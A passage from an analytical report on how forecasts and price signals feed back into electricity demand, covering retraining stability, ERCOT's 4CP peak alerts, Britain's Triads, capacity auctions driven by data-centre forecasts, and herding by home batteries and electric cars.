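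Averaging several past intervals, instead of copying the last one, can stabilize prices when the response is linear, as the retraining examples showed, but real supply and demand curves are nonlinear. In the simulations, averaging rules could stabilize prices that started near the balance for ratios up to about 3. For ratios above 1.05, no averaging rule stabilized prices from every starting point.

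These results come from theory and simulation, and the model leaves out limits on power lines and power stations. An elasticity of 2 is far more than one should expect from households, but the ratio of demand elasticity to supply elasticity can be high even if customers barely react, because supply elasticity shrinks as a grid runs out of cheap plants. If a 1% price rise leads customers to cut their use by 0.1% and generators can add only 0.05%, the ratio is 2. The loop is therefore most likely to become unstable on evenings when supply is tight, which is also when operators most want customers to respond.

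### Customers who postpone their use

In the model above, customers react only to the current price. But a household that delays its laundry because electricity is expensive still has to do the laundry. Zhou, Roozbehani and colleagues (2016), in *Stability Analysis of Wholesale Electricity Markets under Dynamic Consumption Models*, give customers a backlog of postponed use, which costs them βx² in inconvenience when it reaches x units. Generation costs αx². Customers who expect the next price to equal the current one then use

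u = d − (λ_now − λ_last)/(2β)

where d is the amount they originally planned to use. If the price holds steady, they use d, however high the price is. They postpone use only when the price rises, and catch up when it falls.

This memory of the last price makes the market less stable. If customers responded in the same way to the price level alone, the market would settle whenever α/β is below 1. With price memory, it settles only if α/β is below 1/2, because the catching up adds to each swing. In the numerical examples, the price swings shrink by about 3% per interval at a ratio of 0.48 and grow by about 1% per interval at 0.51.

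Memory of past use can offset this instability. Zhou and colleagues add a penalty, ρ(u − d)², for using more or less than planned. Customers then also consider how much they used in the last interval, and the stability condition becomes α/γ < 1/2 + ρ/γ, where γ replaces β as the cost of carrying a backlog. With α = 2.04 and γ = 4, the market is unstable without the penalty, but any ρ above 0.04 stabilizes it. The swings shrink by only 2% per interval at ρ = 0.1 and by 25% at ρ = 1. Customers' reluctance to depart from their plans stabilizes the market, and memory matters because it changes their response. This result is again theoretical and assumes one representative customer and quadratic costs.

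### Price forecasts meant to come true

A market designer can look for price forecasts that will still be correct after customers react to them. *Distributed Coordination of Deferrable Loads* (2020) does this for appliances that can start at any time before a deadline but must then run without interruption, such as a dishwasher that has to finish by morning. A facilitator estimates the best overall schedule from past data, forecasts and models of the system. It uses this schedule to publish probabilistic reference prices for the coming hours. Each appliance bids to minimise its own cost, the market clears once per time step, and the facilitator uses the result to update the reference prices.

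The bidding matters because a correct price forecast may not be enough to coordinate appliances. Suppose 100 identical dishwashers can run in either of two hours, and the price in each hour is 10 cents plus 0.2 cents for every machine running. If they split evenly, both hours cost 20 cents, so that is the correct forecast. But equal prices give no basis for choosing between the hours. If all 100 machines run in the first, it costs 30 cents and the second costs 10. In an auction, each machine can bid up to 20 cents for the first hour, and the market stops accepting bids once 50 machines have started.

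The paper calls such forecasts "self-fulfilling", but this report calls them fixed points of a self-defeating response. The design is theoretical and assumes the appliances are so small and numerous that no single owner can gain by manipulating the price.

*Model in model* (Nitsch and Schimeczek, 2020) proposes a similar idea for AMIRIS, a simulation of the German electricity market in which software agents represent power companies and other participants. Agents that run batteries or other flexible equipment need a price forecast to plan their schedules. With only one such agent, the simulation can supply a perfect forecast, because future demand and renewable output in the simulation are already known. With several such agents, each one's plan changes the price for the others, and calculating the outcome with game theory takes a lot of computing time.

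The conference proposal is to train a neural network to predict prices, accounting for how agents react to the prediction. The network's inputs are past prices and the past and future residual load, which is demand minus renewable generation. The proposal reports no results. If the agents respond strongly, the network's predictions might never stabilize, even if it is retrained on each round of simulated prices.

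### The demand forecast that gives the cheapest schedule

Operators use demand forecasts to decide which power stations to start, and the most accurate forecast may not lead to the cheapest decision. Ellinas, Kekatos and Tsaousoglou, in *Decision-Focused Learning under Decision Dependent Uncertainty for Power Systems with Price-Responsive Demand*, therefore choose the forecast by the total cost that follows from it. Their simulation has three stages:

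- On the day before, the operator decides which power stations to run to meet the forecast at least cost. This also sets the day-ahead prices.
- Customers see the prices and shift their use to cheaper periods. They can move up to 20% above or below their normal use in each period, but can't reduce their total.
- On the day, the operator adjusts the stations it has already started to meet actual demand. It can't start others.

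Customers shift their electricity use away from the forecast peaks, so the operator has paid to start stations it doesn't need. Customers shift that use into periods with a low forecast, when too few stations are running. If the mismatch is large enough, the operator has to waste wind and solar power during the forecast peaks or cut customers off during the low-forecast periods.

The researchers searched for a better forecast with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results of past trials and uses it to choose the next one. For each simulated day, they tried 100 random forecasts and then 20 chosen by this method, running all three stages each time. Over 15 days of six periods each, the average cost was $790,896 with the standard forecast and $658,302 with the tuned one, a saving of 17%. An ideal operator who knew exactly how customers would respond and could schedule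 accordingly would have spent $601,124, so the tuned forecast came within 10% of the ideal. The paper also reports an average saving of 41.9% for what appear to be the same settings, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

On the day that Ellinas and colleagues examine in detail, the tuned forecast led the operator to start more stations than the standard forecast did. These stations were smaller and cost more to run, but they could follow shifts in demand. Under the standard forecast, the few large stations couldn't reduce their output fast enough in the fourth period, so the operator had to waste renewable power. The simulation assigns the same cost to a unit of wasted renewable power as to a unit of unserved demand, which probably makes the savings look larger than they would be on a real grid.

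The method is attractive because an operator could replace only the forecast and leave its scheduling software and market rules unchanged. Ellinas and colleagues point out that operators already adjust their forecasts from experience for similar reasons. However, the method requires many trials. An operator with a good simulation of its customers can test 120 forecasts in a few minutes, but one without would have to test one forecast a day for four months. By then, the weather and the customers would have changed.

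### Setting prices from measured load

An operator can also correct the price as measurements come in, without predicting how customers will respond. Cavraro, Bernstein and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Demand Response Under Stochastic, Price-Dependent User Behavior*, consider a utility that must keep the power flowing into a neighbourhood below a limit. The utility can raise the price for a few hours, but estimates of how much households respond are unreliable, because the responses are small and many other things affect electricity use.

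Suppose load is 100 kilowatts, the limit is 80, and each one-cent price increase cuts load by 10 kilowatts. The right increase is 2 cents. A utility that wrongly expects each cent to cut load by 20 kilowatts would add 1 cent and leave load at 90. If it then measures the load and corrects the price using the same wrong estimate, it adds another half cent, then a quarter cent, and still approaches the right price.

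The controller of Cavraro and colleagues applies this principle by keeping a running penalty that grows while load is above the limit and shrinks while it is below. A higher penalty means a higher price. They tested it in 300 simulated runs on a standard model of a local grid with 25 loaded points. The customers' true sensitivities ranged from 0 to 2, but the controller used a value of 1 for every customer. It still kept average load close to the limit, whereas a utility that calculated its prices in advance from the same value missed it. In further tests, worse estimates of sensitivity moved prices further from the cheapest solution, but the controller still met the limit.

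The simulation also included performatively stable prices, which failed to keep the load within the limit too. To find a stable price, the utility treats the current load as given, so it sees no benefit in raising the price to reduce that load. Retraining would settle on a stable price, but the neighbourhood would stay overloaded.

A second test used minute-by-minute consumption data from real homes but simulated their response to prices. The utility that calculated prices in advance cut load more than necessary and had the highest costs. The feedback controller's costs were slightly higher than those of a method given perfect information about the customers.

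As with retraining, the swings grow if the corrections are too large. In the example, this would happen if the utility expected a cut of less than 5 kilowatts per cent. The theorem in the paper rules this out by limiting the size of each correction. Smaller corrections are safer but slower, and *Online Feedback Optimization for Constrained Stochastic Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Lauand and Dall'Anese, 2026) quantifies the trade-off. In its error bound, smaller steps reduce the error from random noise but increase the error from changing conditions. Its controller tracks the stable solution instead of the optimal one. In its small simulation, the operator also controls three solar installations directly, so it doesn't depend on prices alone to adjust the power flow.

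Feedback can also work from one day to the next. *Learning to Price Electricity for Optimal Demand Response* (Shang, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to set 24 hourly prices from forecasts of temperature and sunshine. Each evening, the operator adjusts the network to charge more in hours when that day's net demand (consumption minus renewable supply) was high. The paper proves that net demand alone gives the right direction for the adjustment, without the operator knowing households' needs, if households only move their use between hours and choose the cheapest schedule that meets those needs.

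In a simulation of 486 homes, these prices kept the daily peak in demand lower than a flat rate did on most summer days in San Francisco, Atlanta and Phoenix. The reduction was largest in Atlanta, because households in San Francisco used little air conditioning and those in Phoenix needed it too much to delay using it. The case study assumes that every home has automatic controls that respond to the price, which is far from true today. Shang and colleagues warn that with a limited number of homes, many may shift their use at the same time.

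### Data-centre forecasts in capacity auctions

Demand forecasts can also raise prices years before the demand arrives. In a capacity auction, a grid operator pays power stations to be available in a future year, and uses its forecast of peak demand to decide how much capacity to buy. The forecast now includes many data centres that are not yet built. Shang and colleagues cite a 2024 report in which the US Department of Energy expected data centres' electricity use to double or triple by 2028.

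A small increase in the demand forecast can be expensive because the operator pays every power station that wins in the auction the same price. Suppose that an operator buys 100,000 megawatts and that each extra 1,000 megawatts of forecast demand raises the price by $50 per megawatt per day. If the operator adds 3,000 megawatts to its forecast for planned data centres, customers pay about $5.5 billion more that year, even if the data centres never open.

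The most prominent case is PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern US states and Washington, D.C. Its capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, recalculated the later year's auction without data centres and estimated that they had added $9.3 billion to a total bill of $14.7 billion. Its estimates of the cost added by data centres total about $23 billion for the three auctions held between July 2024 and December 2025.

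People disagree about how much of the price increase to blame on forecasts. The monitor's estimates cover data centres already running as well as expected ones, so only part of the cost comes from demand that doesn't exist yet. PJM also attributed the first jump to power-station closures and to new rules that gave many stations less credit for the capacity they offered. These causes overlap, because without the closures the same data centres would have raised the price by less. The forecasts may also be too high, since a developer can ask several utilities for a connection and build only one data centre.

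The operator can't correct such a forecast as quickly as it can correct a five-minute price. It may take years to learn whether the data centres will arrive, and new power stations also take years to build, so several auctions can pass before either shows up in the data. High capacity prices may discourage a few data centres, but electricity is only part of what they cost to build and run, so the forecast probably changes what everybody pays much more than the demand it predicts.

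## Peak-demand alerts that move the peak

Grid operators also use peak demand to divide up costs. Under coincident-peak pricing, a large customer's share of the cost of power lines or standby capacity depends on how much electricity it uses during the coincident peak, the interval when demand on the whole grid is highest. The argument is that engineers build a grid to meet its highest demand, so the customers who use it then should pay for it. A factory can avoid much of a year's charge by stopping for the few minutes of the coincident peak.

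The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid in most of the state, bases a charge called 4CP on how much power a customer draws in four 15-minute intervals, the ones with the highest grid-wide demand in each month from June to September. The charge appears on the following year's bills. Chen, Sethuraman and Xu (2025) note in *Gaming on Coincident Peak Shaving* that it can make up as much as 30% of an organisation's electricity costs. At about $67 per kilowatt, a site that draws 100 megawatts in all four intervals pays $6.7 million a year, or about $1.7 million per interval.

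Customers learn which interval counted only after the month ends, so they rely on forecasts. ERCOT publishes demand forecasts, and private firms sell alerts that name the most likely peak intervals. But if enough customers switch off when they receive an alert, demand in that interval drops and the peak may move to another interval. Avoiding the charge also means responding to many false alarms. *Modeling Coincident Peak Pricing in Electricity Markets* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites research on a similar scheme in Ontario, where even customers with the best prediction methods had to cut their use ten or more times to be sure of avoiding some peaks.

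### When no alert can be right

Suppose that without alerts, demand would be 100 gigawatts in hour A and 97 in hour B, and that customers who together use 5 gigawatts switch off in whichever hour an alert service names.

| Hour named | Demand in A | Demand in B | Actual peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 97 | A, at 100 |
| A | 95 | 97 | B, at 97 |
| B | 100 | 92 | A, at 100 |
| A to 80% of customers, B to 20% | 96 | 96 | Tie, at 96 |

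Whichever hour the service announces to all customers, the other becomes the peak, because the customers' 5 gigawatts exceed the 3-gigawatt gap between the hours. If only 2 gigawatts responded, hour A would still have the highest demand, at 98 gigawatts, and an alert for A would be right.

Publishing a probability doesn't solve the problem by itself. Let q be the published probability that A will be the peak, and suppose that a share q of the customers switch off in A and the rest in B. Demand is then 100 − 5q in A and 92 + 5q in B, so A is certain to be the peak if q is below 0.8, and B is if q is above 0.8. The true probability jumps from 1 to 0 at q = 0.8 and doesn't equal q on either side, so the 1954 proof that a correct forecast exists doesn't apply. At exactly 0.8 the hours tie, and the forecast would be correct only if whatever broke the tie happened to favour A four times out of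 five.

Uncertainty about the weather can make a correct forecast possible again by smoothing the jump. If the gap between the two hours also varies randomly along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 gigawatt, the correct probability for A is about 74%. A forecaster who tried to find this value by repeatedly publishing the latest observed frequency would move away from it, because near that point, raising the published probability by one percentage point lowers the true one by about 3.3 points.

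An alert can be wrong and still lower the peak, as the operator wanted. Naming interval A lowers the peak from 100 gigawatts to 97, which is three quarters of the reduction the best split would achieve. If everyone had ignored the alert, it would have been right, but the peak would have stayed at 100. An operator who judged alert services by how often they named the right interval could therefore prefer the ones that customers ignore.

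Customers who followed the alert switched off in hour A but ran normally in hour B, the hour that set the charge. They pay as much as if they had done nothing, even though their effort helped the grid. After a few summers like that, they might reasonably cancel their subscriptions.

### The Sunday peak in Texas

Something similar happened in June 2024, according to Grid Status' *ERCOT's 4CP Summer Demand Roller Coaster Takes Off as Storage Flips Outcomes*. Most large users thought Thursday 27 June had set the month's peak. Many still cut their use at peak hours over the next few days, but on Sunday 30 June nearly all of them ran as normal. The official peak came at 17:45 that Sunday, 230 megawatts above Thursday's, and was the first coincident peak in the scheme to fall on a Sunday.

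Battery charging made the official peak harder to spot. ERCOT subtracts the electricity used to charge grid batteries when calculating the official peak, but most users were watching live figures for total demand, which include it. Batteries were charging at over 500 megawatts during the expected peak on Thursday and at only 63 megawatts on Sunday. Thursday was therefore roughly 200 megawatts higher by total demand, but lower by the official measure. The Sunday interval ranked only 33rd in June by total demand. From 2016 to 2023, 78% of official peaks had also been the month's highest interval by total demand, and only one had ranked below third.

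The users' behaviour also mattered, because the gap was only 230 megawatts. Grid Status points out that a handful of Bitcoin mines in Texas were each large enough to have moved the official peak alone. The flexible users did not cut on Sunday as they had on earlier days, because they believed the peak had passed. If they had, Thursday would probably have remained the peak.

The mistake was expensive, but the strategy still saved money. A 100-megawatt site that ran at full power on that Sunday and shut down for the other three peaks would have paid about $1.7 million and avoided $5 million. Grid Status also blames fatigue, since some companies had been on "red alert" for five or six days by then, and newer ones often lacked the staff to follow every warning. Grid Status sells estimates of the official peak, so it has an interest in showing that the free figures are misleading, but its explanation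 fits how ERCOT calculates the charge.

The difference between the two measures has probably become more important since then. Texas batteries often charge in the late afternoon, when solar power keeps prices low, and sell after sunset. They charged at 600 megawatts or less in 90% of intervals in the first half of June 2024, and a year later that threshold had risen to 1,600 megawatts. Anyone tracking the official peak in real time now has to subtract this charging, which is large and changes quickly.

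### How much the peak falls

ERCOT's figures suggest that customers' cuts lower the peak considerably. In *Summer 2025 Operational and Market Review*, Woodfin and Collins (2025) report that the summer's highest demand was 83,878 megawatts, on 18 August between 4 and 5 p.m. They put the largest reduction that day at about 3,151 megawatts for cryptocurrency miners and about 1,501 for other customers avoiding the 4CP charge. They estimate that without these cuts the peak would have been 88,530 megawatts, above the grid's record of 85,508 megawatts, set in August 2023 (Butler, 2026, *ERCOT Operations*).

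The estimate of 88,530 is the sum of the other three numbers, so it would be too high if either group made its largest cuts outside the peak hour. It also doesn't measure how much of the reduction came from peak alerts. Miners can save money by shutting down whenever electricity is expensive, which it sometimes is on hot afternoons with high demand. A reduction of 5% is plausible, but the part that alerts caused could be much smaller.

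Britain's grid operator had to make similar estimates every winter. Its version of the charge was based on the three half-hours of highest demand between November and February that were at least ten days apart, called Triads. Suppliers and consultants sent Triad warnings, and many businesses switched off equipment in response.

Caplin's *Customer Demand Management* describes how National Grid forecast this response. Staff first estimated Triad avoidance at five o'clock the evening before, then revised the estimate that night and again in the morning, once the Triad warnings had arrived. The operator's demand forecast thus included a forecast of how people would react to other companies' forecasts. If National Grid had ignored the warnings, it would have scheduled too much generation for the evening.

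Afterwards, National Grid staff compared the day's demand with that of a similar day without Triad avoidance, adjusted for small wind and solar installations, and attributed the remaining difference to customers who had switched off. Caplin calls this "Art not science!" because it was often unclear which earlier day matched best. National Grid counted 35 occasions of Triad avoidance this way in one year, up from 24 the year before, and the cuts had also grown larger. Caplin concludes that the cuts reduced peak demand, and notes that similar levels of demand across the winter led to several periods of avoidance.

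The trend in the peaks is weaker evidence. *The end of the Triads*, by the energy supplier Drax, reports that average demand in the Triads fell by almost 17% over ten years, and that demand in one of them was below 40 gigawatts for the first time in the winter of 2022/23. But Drax suggests high electricity prices and better energy efficiency as possible reasons for that winter's low demand, and either could have reduced demand even if nobody followed an alert.

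### Reacting to the latest plan or to the average

Zhang and colleagues use a simulation to test how much the result depends on how customers predict one another. They start with ERCOT's demand on the peak day of 2023 and assume that 5,000 megawatts of it comes from identical large users who can shift their consumption. In the basic case, five users draw 1,000 megawatts each. A user can shut down completely in any interval but must consume the same total over the day and never draw more than a fixed maximum. Every 15 minutes, the users revise their plans for the rest of the day to lower their combined bill for energy and the peak charge.

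The researchers compare two ways of making these revisions. Under "best-response dynamics", each user assumes that everyone else will stick to their latest plans. Under "fictitious play", each user expects the others to follow the average of all their plans so far. The table shows how the peak changed for different numbers of users and limits on how much each could draw.

| Change in the peak | Reacting to the latest plans | Reacting to the average |
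|---|---|---|
| Average of all cases | −2.15% | −5.53% |
| Largest reduction | −5.42% | −5.85% |
| Worst result | +1.08% | −4.91% |

A reduction of 5.85% is about 5,000 megawatts on that day, so in the best cases the users removed almost their entire load from the peak. The increase of 1.08% is about 920 megawatts. It occurred when each user could draw at most 1,200 megawatts, which limited the combined increase from all five to 1,000 megawatts in any interval. Nearly all of them must therefore have been running at full power during the new peak.

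The tight limit causes trouble because a user who shuts down for an hour then needs five hours at full power to catch up. If all users leave the same interval at once, they also crowd into the same remaining intervals. With a limit of 1,800 megawatts, the peak fell by about 4.2% even if users reacted only to the latest plans. With the total flexible load held constant, the number of users usually made little difference.

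Finer control also helped. In a second set of simulations, some users could only shut down completely for one, two or three hours, while others could also cut their demand by half in the busiest hours. The second group reduced the peak more, because their shifts were less concentrated in a few cheap hours.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that grid operators publish smoothed probabilities for each interval, so that customers react less to the latest change. Averaging works here for the same reason that training on older data stabilizes a self-defeating forecast. This approach seems right when customers are reacting to one another within a day, but an average would be slow to reflect a real change in the weather.

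The starting data has a weakness. Zhang and colleagues assume that customers' response to the charge had only a minor effect on the demand recorded in 2023. But Chen and colleagues cite an estimate from ERCOT's annual demand-response report that 4CP customers cut 3,500 megawatts at the peak. If peak demand would have been that much higher without those cuts, the gap between the busiest hours and the others was larger than in the simulation, and the peak would have been harder to move.

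### One alert or several

Most customers follow an alert service instead of predicting what other customers will do. Zhang and colleagues simulate this with services that rank the eight most likely peak intervals. The simulated customers shut down completely in the top two and halve their demand in the third and in three of the other five, chosen at random. They make up the lost consumption when electricity is cheapest.

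A "naive" service ranks intervals by what demand would be if nobody responded. When all users followed it, the original peak fell, but new peaks formed close to the intervals it had flagged. This is herding, which can also happen when many batteries respond to the same price. A "response-aware" service predicts demand assuming everyone follows the naive ranking, then warns about the new peaks. The peak fell furthest when users were split between the two services.

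The two-hour example shows why a mixture of the two services works better. The naive service predicts a peak in hour A. The response-aware service assumes everybody will leave A, so it predicts a peak in B. If everybody subscribes to the response-aware service, demand in A stays at 100 gigawatts and the alert doesn't lower the peak. The response-aware prediction is right only while enough people follow the naive service. With 80% of the flexible load following the naive service and 20% following the response-aware one, demand reaches 96 gigawatts in both hours.

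Customers could split between the hours if they trusted different services, but nothing ensures that they would split in the right proportions. A single service could also deliberately send different alerts to different customers. It would have to know roughly how much load each customer would switch off, and explain to some of them why it had told them to avoid the hour less likely to be the peak.

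Chen and colleagues are more optimistic about customers who respond to one another directly. In their main model, two users or groups of users shift demand between two periods, at a cost that rises with the square of the amount shifted. They prove that a stable equilibrium exists: neither user can gain by changing plans alone, and gradual adjustments lead back to it. At this equilibrium, peak demand is about as low as a central planner could make it.

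However, the total cost of shifting can be higher than under the planner. A planner would ask the customers who can shift most cheaply to shift the most, but under the charge, each customer shifts to reduce its own bill. Chen and colleagues find that the extra cost grows with customers' flexibility and with the differences in their shifting costs.

The two papers reach different conclusions about stability mainly because they assume different costs. In Chen and colleagues' model, each extra megawatt is more expensive to shift than the last, which discourages sudden moves. Zhang and colleagues leave out the cost of shifting and let users change their whole plan at once. They use a two-period example to show that there may then be no equilibrium if the gap between the periods is smaller than the flexible load. A factory that spoils a batch by stopping is closer to the first model, and a Bitcoin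 mine that can stop within minutes is closer to the second.

Texas may be moving toward the less stable case. Butler reports that projects with a combined demand of about 438 gigawatts were seeking connection to ERCOT's grid in May 2026, about 89% of it for data centres. That is five times the record peak, and developers will probably never build much of it. But if even 2% went ahead and could switch off at the peak, the flexible load would grow by almost 9 gigawatts.

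### Changing the charge

Regulators have worried more about who pays when the alerts are right than about wrong alerts. A lower peak may let a grid avoid building new lines, but it doesn't reduce the cost of those already built. Chen and colleagues count the 3,500-megawatt reduction in Texas as a saving of about $234.5 million. Other customers, including households, have to pay whatever part of that sum would have gone toward existing lines.

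This was one reason Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, began the review that ended most Triad charges. Since April 2023, according to Drax, businesses have paid the largest part of the transmission charge as a fixed daily amount based on the size of their connection. Only about 3% of the total still depends on the Triads, so businesses have little reason to follow Triad warnings.

In the winter of 2022/23, Britain's grid operator introduced another scheme, the Demand Flexibility Service, which paid customers to use less electricity at times it announced. Bidders in its test events could get £3,000 per megawatt-hour. Such a payment rewards a cut in the announced period even if demand peaks later, so customers don't have to guess what everybody else will do.

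Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, requires the state's Public Utility Commission to review the 4CP charge and amend its rules by 31 December 2026. In a draft report open for comments until April 2026, commission staff recommended using more peaks and longer intervals, according to Mondaq's *Request for Comments on Texas PUCT Draft Report Regarding Transmission Cost Recovery*. In July, the commission proposed replacing the four summer intervals with twelve, one in each month, and lengthening them to 30 minutes (Public Utility Commission of Texas, 2026, *Proposal for Publication of Amendments*). It accepted comments until 11 August. That day, Masum (2026) wrote in *Who Pays for the High-Powered Grid that Data Centers Need?* that it was an open question whether data centres would have to pay directly for wider grid upgrades.

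With twelve peaks and the same yearly rate, missing one would cost a third as much as it does now. The Sunday mistake would have cost the 100-megawatt site about $560,000. But each month would still have a single peak interval that could move when customers responded, and they would have to watch for it all year. The proposal still subtracts battery charging, so the live figures could continue to mislead customers.

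The proposal's bigger change for large new customers is a minimum bill, which would apply for 20 years and be based on either the peak demand they contract for or their own highest use. A data centre could then no longer avoid most of its share of the costs by switching off during the peak, so an alert would be worth much less to it.

Shah and Marden (2025), in *Playing with Peaks*, compare coincident-peak pricing with a charge on each customer's own highest use, whenever it occurs. They prove that the coincident-peak charge never leads to a higher peak in equilibrium if everybody knows in advance how much inflexible customers will use, but that it can when this demand is uncertain. In their example, two flexible customers each need 6 units of electricity over two periods. Inflexible customers use 12 units in either the first period (60% chance) or the second (40% chance).

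Under the coincident-peak charge, both flexible customers put all their use in the second period, because it is less likely to be the peak. If the inflexible demand also arrives then, the peak is 24. Six times out of ten it doesn't, and the peak is 12. Under a charge on their own highest use, the customers spread their use evenly and the peak is always 18. Shah and Marden compare the worst outcomes, but the coincident-peak charge does slightly better on average here, with a mean peak of 16.8. An operator with little spare capacity might still prefer the charge that keeps the peak at 18.

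They also suggest keeping the coincident-peak charge but making it rise more than proportionally with use, so that doubling consumption at the peak more than doubles the bill. This gives customers a reason to spread their use over several periods instead of concentrating it in one they hope won't be the peak. In their simulations with uncertain demand, this lowered the worst peak compared with the ordinary coincident-peak charge, and steeper charges lowered it further.

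## Charging load that follows a shared price signal

Factories and Bitcoin miners have to guess when the peak will come, but the owner of an electric car or a home battery can learn the cheapest hour a day ahead by choosing real-time pricing, a tariff that passes on each hour's wholesale price. Software then charges the battery in that hour each night. Hirth (2026) notes in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* that a car on a three-phase home connection charges at 11 kilowatts, more than the peak load of a typical single-family house. Recharging after a typical day's driving takes less than an hour, so the car can wait for the lowest price.

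Suppose that 100 homes share a transformer, and that their combined load peaks at 170 kilowatts at seven in the evening and falls to a low of 70 at three in the morning. Electricity is cheapest at three because demand across the country is also low then. If 20 of the homes have cars that all charge at three, the load at that hour rises to 290 kilowatts, which is higher than the evening peak.

A load forecast fitted to the previous year's data would still predict 70 kilowatts. In those data, low prices coincided with low load because both occurred while people were asleep. Once chargers follow the price, the lowest price brings the highest load. Refitting the model may not help for long. If cars across the country charge at three and electricity retailers start to expect it, the retailers buy more electricity for that hour. Its price then rises, and the cars charge at two or four instead.

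### Announcing prices until the plans settle

Researchers found this kind of herding before many people owned electric cars. In 2011, Gottwalt and colleagues simulated 1,000 German households whose washing machines, freezers and heaters followed hourly wholesale prices. The highest hourly load rose from about 1.1 megawatts to about 1.4, according to *The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026).

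Flath and Gottwalt (2016) returned to the problem, this time for electric cars. They distinguished "open-loop" prices, which stay the same whatever load they attract, from "closed-loop" prices, which change with the load. According to Hirth's review of car studies, Flath and Gottwalt's simulation of 900 households produced a new peak with open-loop prices but not with closed-loop ones. They also found that desynchronised rates, which keep customers from all responding at the same moment, reduced the most extreme spikes.

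Prices that change with the load help only if they settle. In one approach, a coordinator announces prices for the coming night, every car replies with a charging plan, and the coordinator recalculates the prices from the combined plan. They repeat this until the plans stop changing, and the cars start charging only after that. *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks* (Hirth, 2026) summarises two results from 2013. Ma and colleagues proved that there is a single equilibrium close to "valley filling", in which cars charge most when other demand is lowest, so that total demand stays level through the night. Gan and colleagues proved that charging in response to a broadcast price can converge to valley filling.

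Grammatico, Parise and colleagues (2014), in *Decentralized Convergence to Nash Equilibria in Constrained Deterministic Mean Field Control*, worked out when such an exchange converges. In their "mean-field" model, each car responds only to the average plan and is too small to change that average by itself. It chooses the plan u that minimises

δ‖u − z‖² + 2(az + c)·u

- u is the amount the car charges in each period. It must add up to the energy the driver needs and stay within the charger's limits.
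- z is the average plan of all the cars, as the coordinator last announced it.
- 2(az + c) is the price in each period, where a determines how steeply the price rises with the cars' average charging and c represents all other demand.
- δ is the size of a penalty for departing from the average plan.

If the coordinator simply announces each new average, the plans converge whenever δ > a/2. The simplest case is when no car is at its charging limit. Each round then multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by 1 − a/δ, which lies between −1 and 1 only if δ > a/2. This is the same contraction condition as for repeated retraining.

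For example, suppose the equilibrium splits charging equally between two hours, but the coordinator starts by announcing that 60% will be in the first. If δ is 0.8a, the factor is −0.25, and the average share in the first hour goes to 47.5% and then 50.6%. If δ is 0.4a, the factor is −1.5, and the average share goes to 35%, 72.5% and 16%, until all the cars alternate between charging in one hour and charging in the other.

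Grammatico and colleagues included the penalty because, without it, each car would move as much charging as possible to the cheapest hour, however small the price difference. Ordinary tariffs include no such penalty, and a large one would distort the charging plans, so a designer would want to keep it small. The researchers prove that any penalty above zero is enough for the plans to settle if the coordinator moves only part of the way toward each new average, in steps that shrink slowly enough. In their simulation with a δ of 0.0001, the plans kept cycling under plain updating, but the shrinking steps led to valley filling. Retraining on all past data stabilizes a self-defeating forecast in the same way.

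The final plans are only approximately an equilibrium, because each car's plan leaves out that car's own small effect on the average. The most one car could save by changing its plan while the others keep theirs shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of cars.

### Home batteries that move the wholesale price

Real-time pricing doesn't involve this exchange, because the auction posts each price once and the batteries respond. Lion Hirth, an energy economist in Berlin, argues that the wholesale market can still spread out the charging, and that most researchers have missed this.

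For the battery study, Hirth went through more than 360 papers and found one field experiment and 18 simulations that measured how price-following home batteries affect a local grid. Almost all of them found a new peak, and in some the peak doubled or tripled. None of the simulations let the batteries affect the price. That is reasonable for a single neighbourhood but not for millions of homes, whose batteries would raise the price by charging at once. In the car study, Hirth found that 34 of 38 simulations also fixed the price in advance. The other four found lower peaks than fixed-price studies with similar numbers of cars.

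Hirth then simulated 100 German single-family homes behind one transformer for every hour of 2025. Half of them have solar panels, and up to 50 have a battery that stores 8 kilowatt-hours and charges at 4 kilowatts. Each household schedules its battery to minimise its bill, with perfect knowledge of prices. The simulation represents the whole country with 190,000 copies of this neighbourhood.

In the model, the wholesale price rises with the cube of the country's net load, which is demand minus wind and solar power, plus battery charging and minus battery discharging. Hirth estimated the strength of this relationship from German prices in 2025 and carried over the part of each hour's price that the formula didn't explain. Without home batteries, the formula gives an average price of €91 per megawatt-hour and 617 hours of negative prices, compared with actual figures of €89 and 576.

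Finally, Hirth solved for a fixed point, an equilibrium in which prices match total demand, including demand from the batteries, and no owner can save money by charging at a different time.

The table compares this equilibrium with the usual method of fixing prices in advance. It shows how the neighbourhood's peak changes when half the homes have a battery or a price-following car. Hirth measures the import peak as the homes' combined draw from the grid, averaged over the busiest 1% of hours, and the export peak as the same average for the power they send back.

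| Peak | Fixed prices | Responsive prices |
|---|---|---|
| Import, home batteries | +83% | −6% |
| Import, cars | +260% | +5% |
| Export, cars | +115% | −6% |

With fixed prices, new import peaks appear, usually on winter nights, once 15–20% of homes have a battery. Below that level, batteries lower the peak with either fixed or responsive prices, because they charge when the neighbourhood is quiet and discharge when it is busy. When 50% of homes have a battery, all the batteries charge or discharge at full power together in 169 hours of the year with fixed prices, compared with 7 hours with responsive prices.

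There are two reasons for this. The batteries raise the price in the cheapest hours until several hours cost the same, so charging spreads over them. They also narrow the gap between high and low prices, which makes it less profitable to buy electricity at night and sell it later. Households then use their batteries more to store their own solar power, and the best time to do that differs from house to house.

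The figures for cars leave out some of the extra load because Hirth subtracts the growth in total consumption, reasoning that a higher peak is normal when people use more electricity. Without this adjustment, cars in a similar run for the battery study raised the import peak by 24% with responsive prices and 324% with fixed ones. A transformer has to carry the whole increase, so 24% is the more useful number for a grid planner. Hirth expects most transformers to easily absorb increases of up to 25%, and no run with responsive prices in the battery study exceeded that.

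The results varied little when Hirth made the price curve steeper or flatter, or used other measures of the peak. Batteries with more storage or higher power sometimes raised the import peak even with responsive prices, but always by much less than with fixed prices.

### Who predicts the charging

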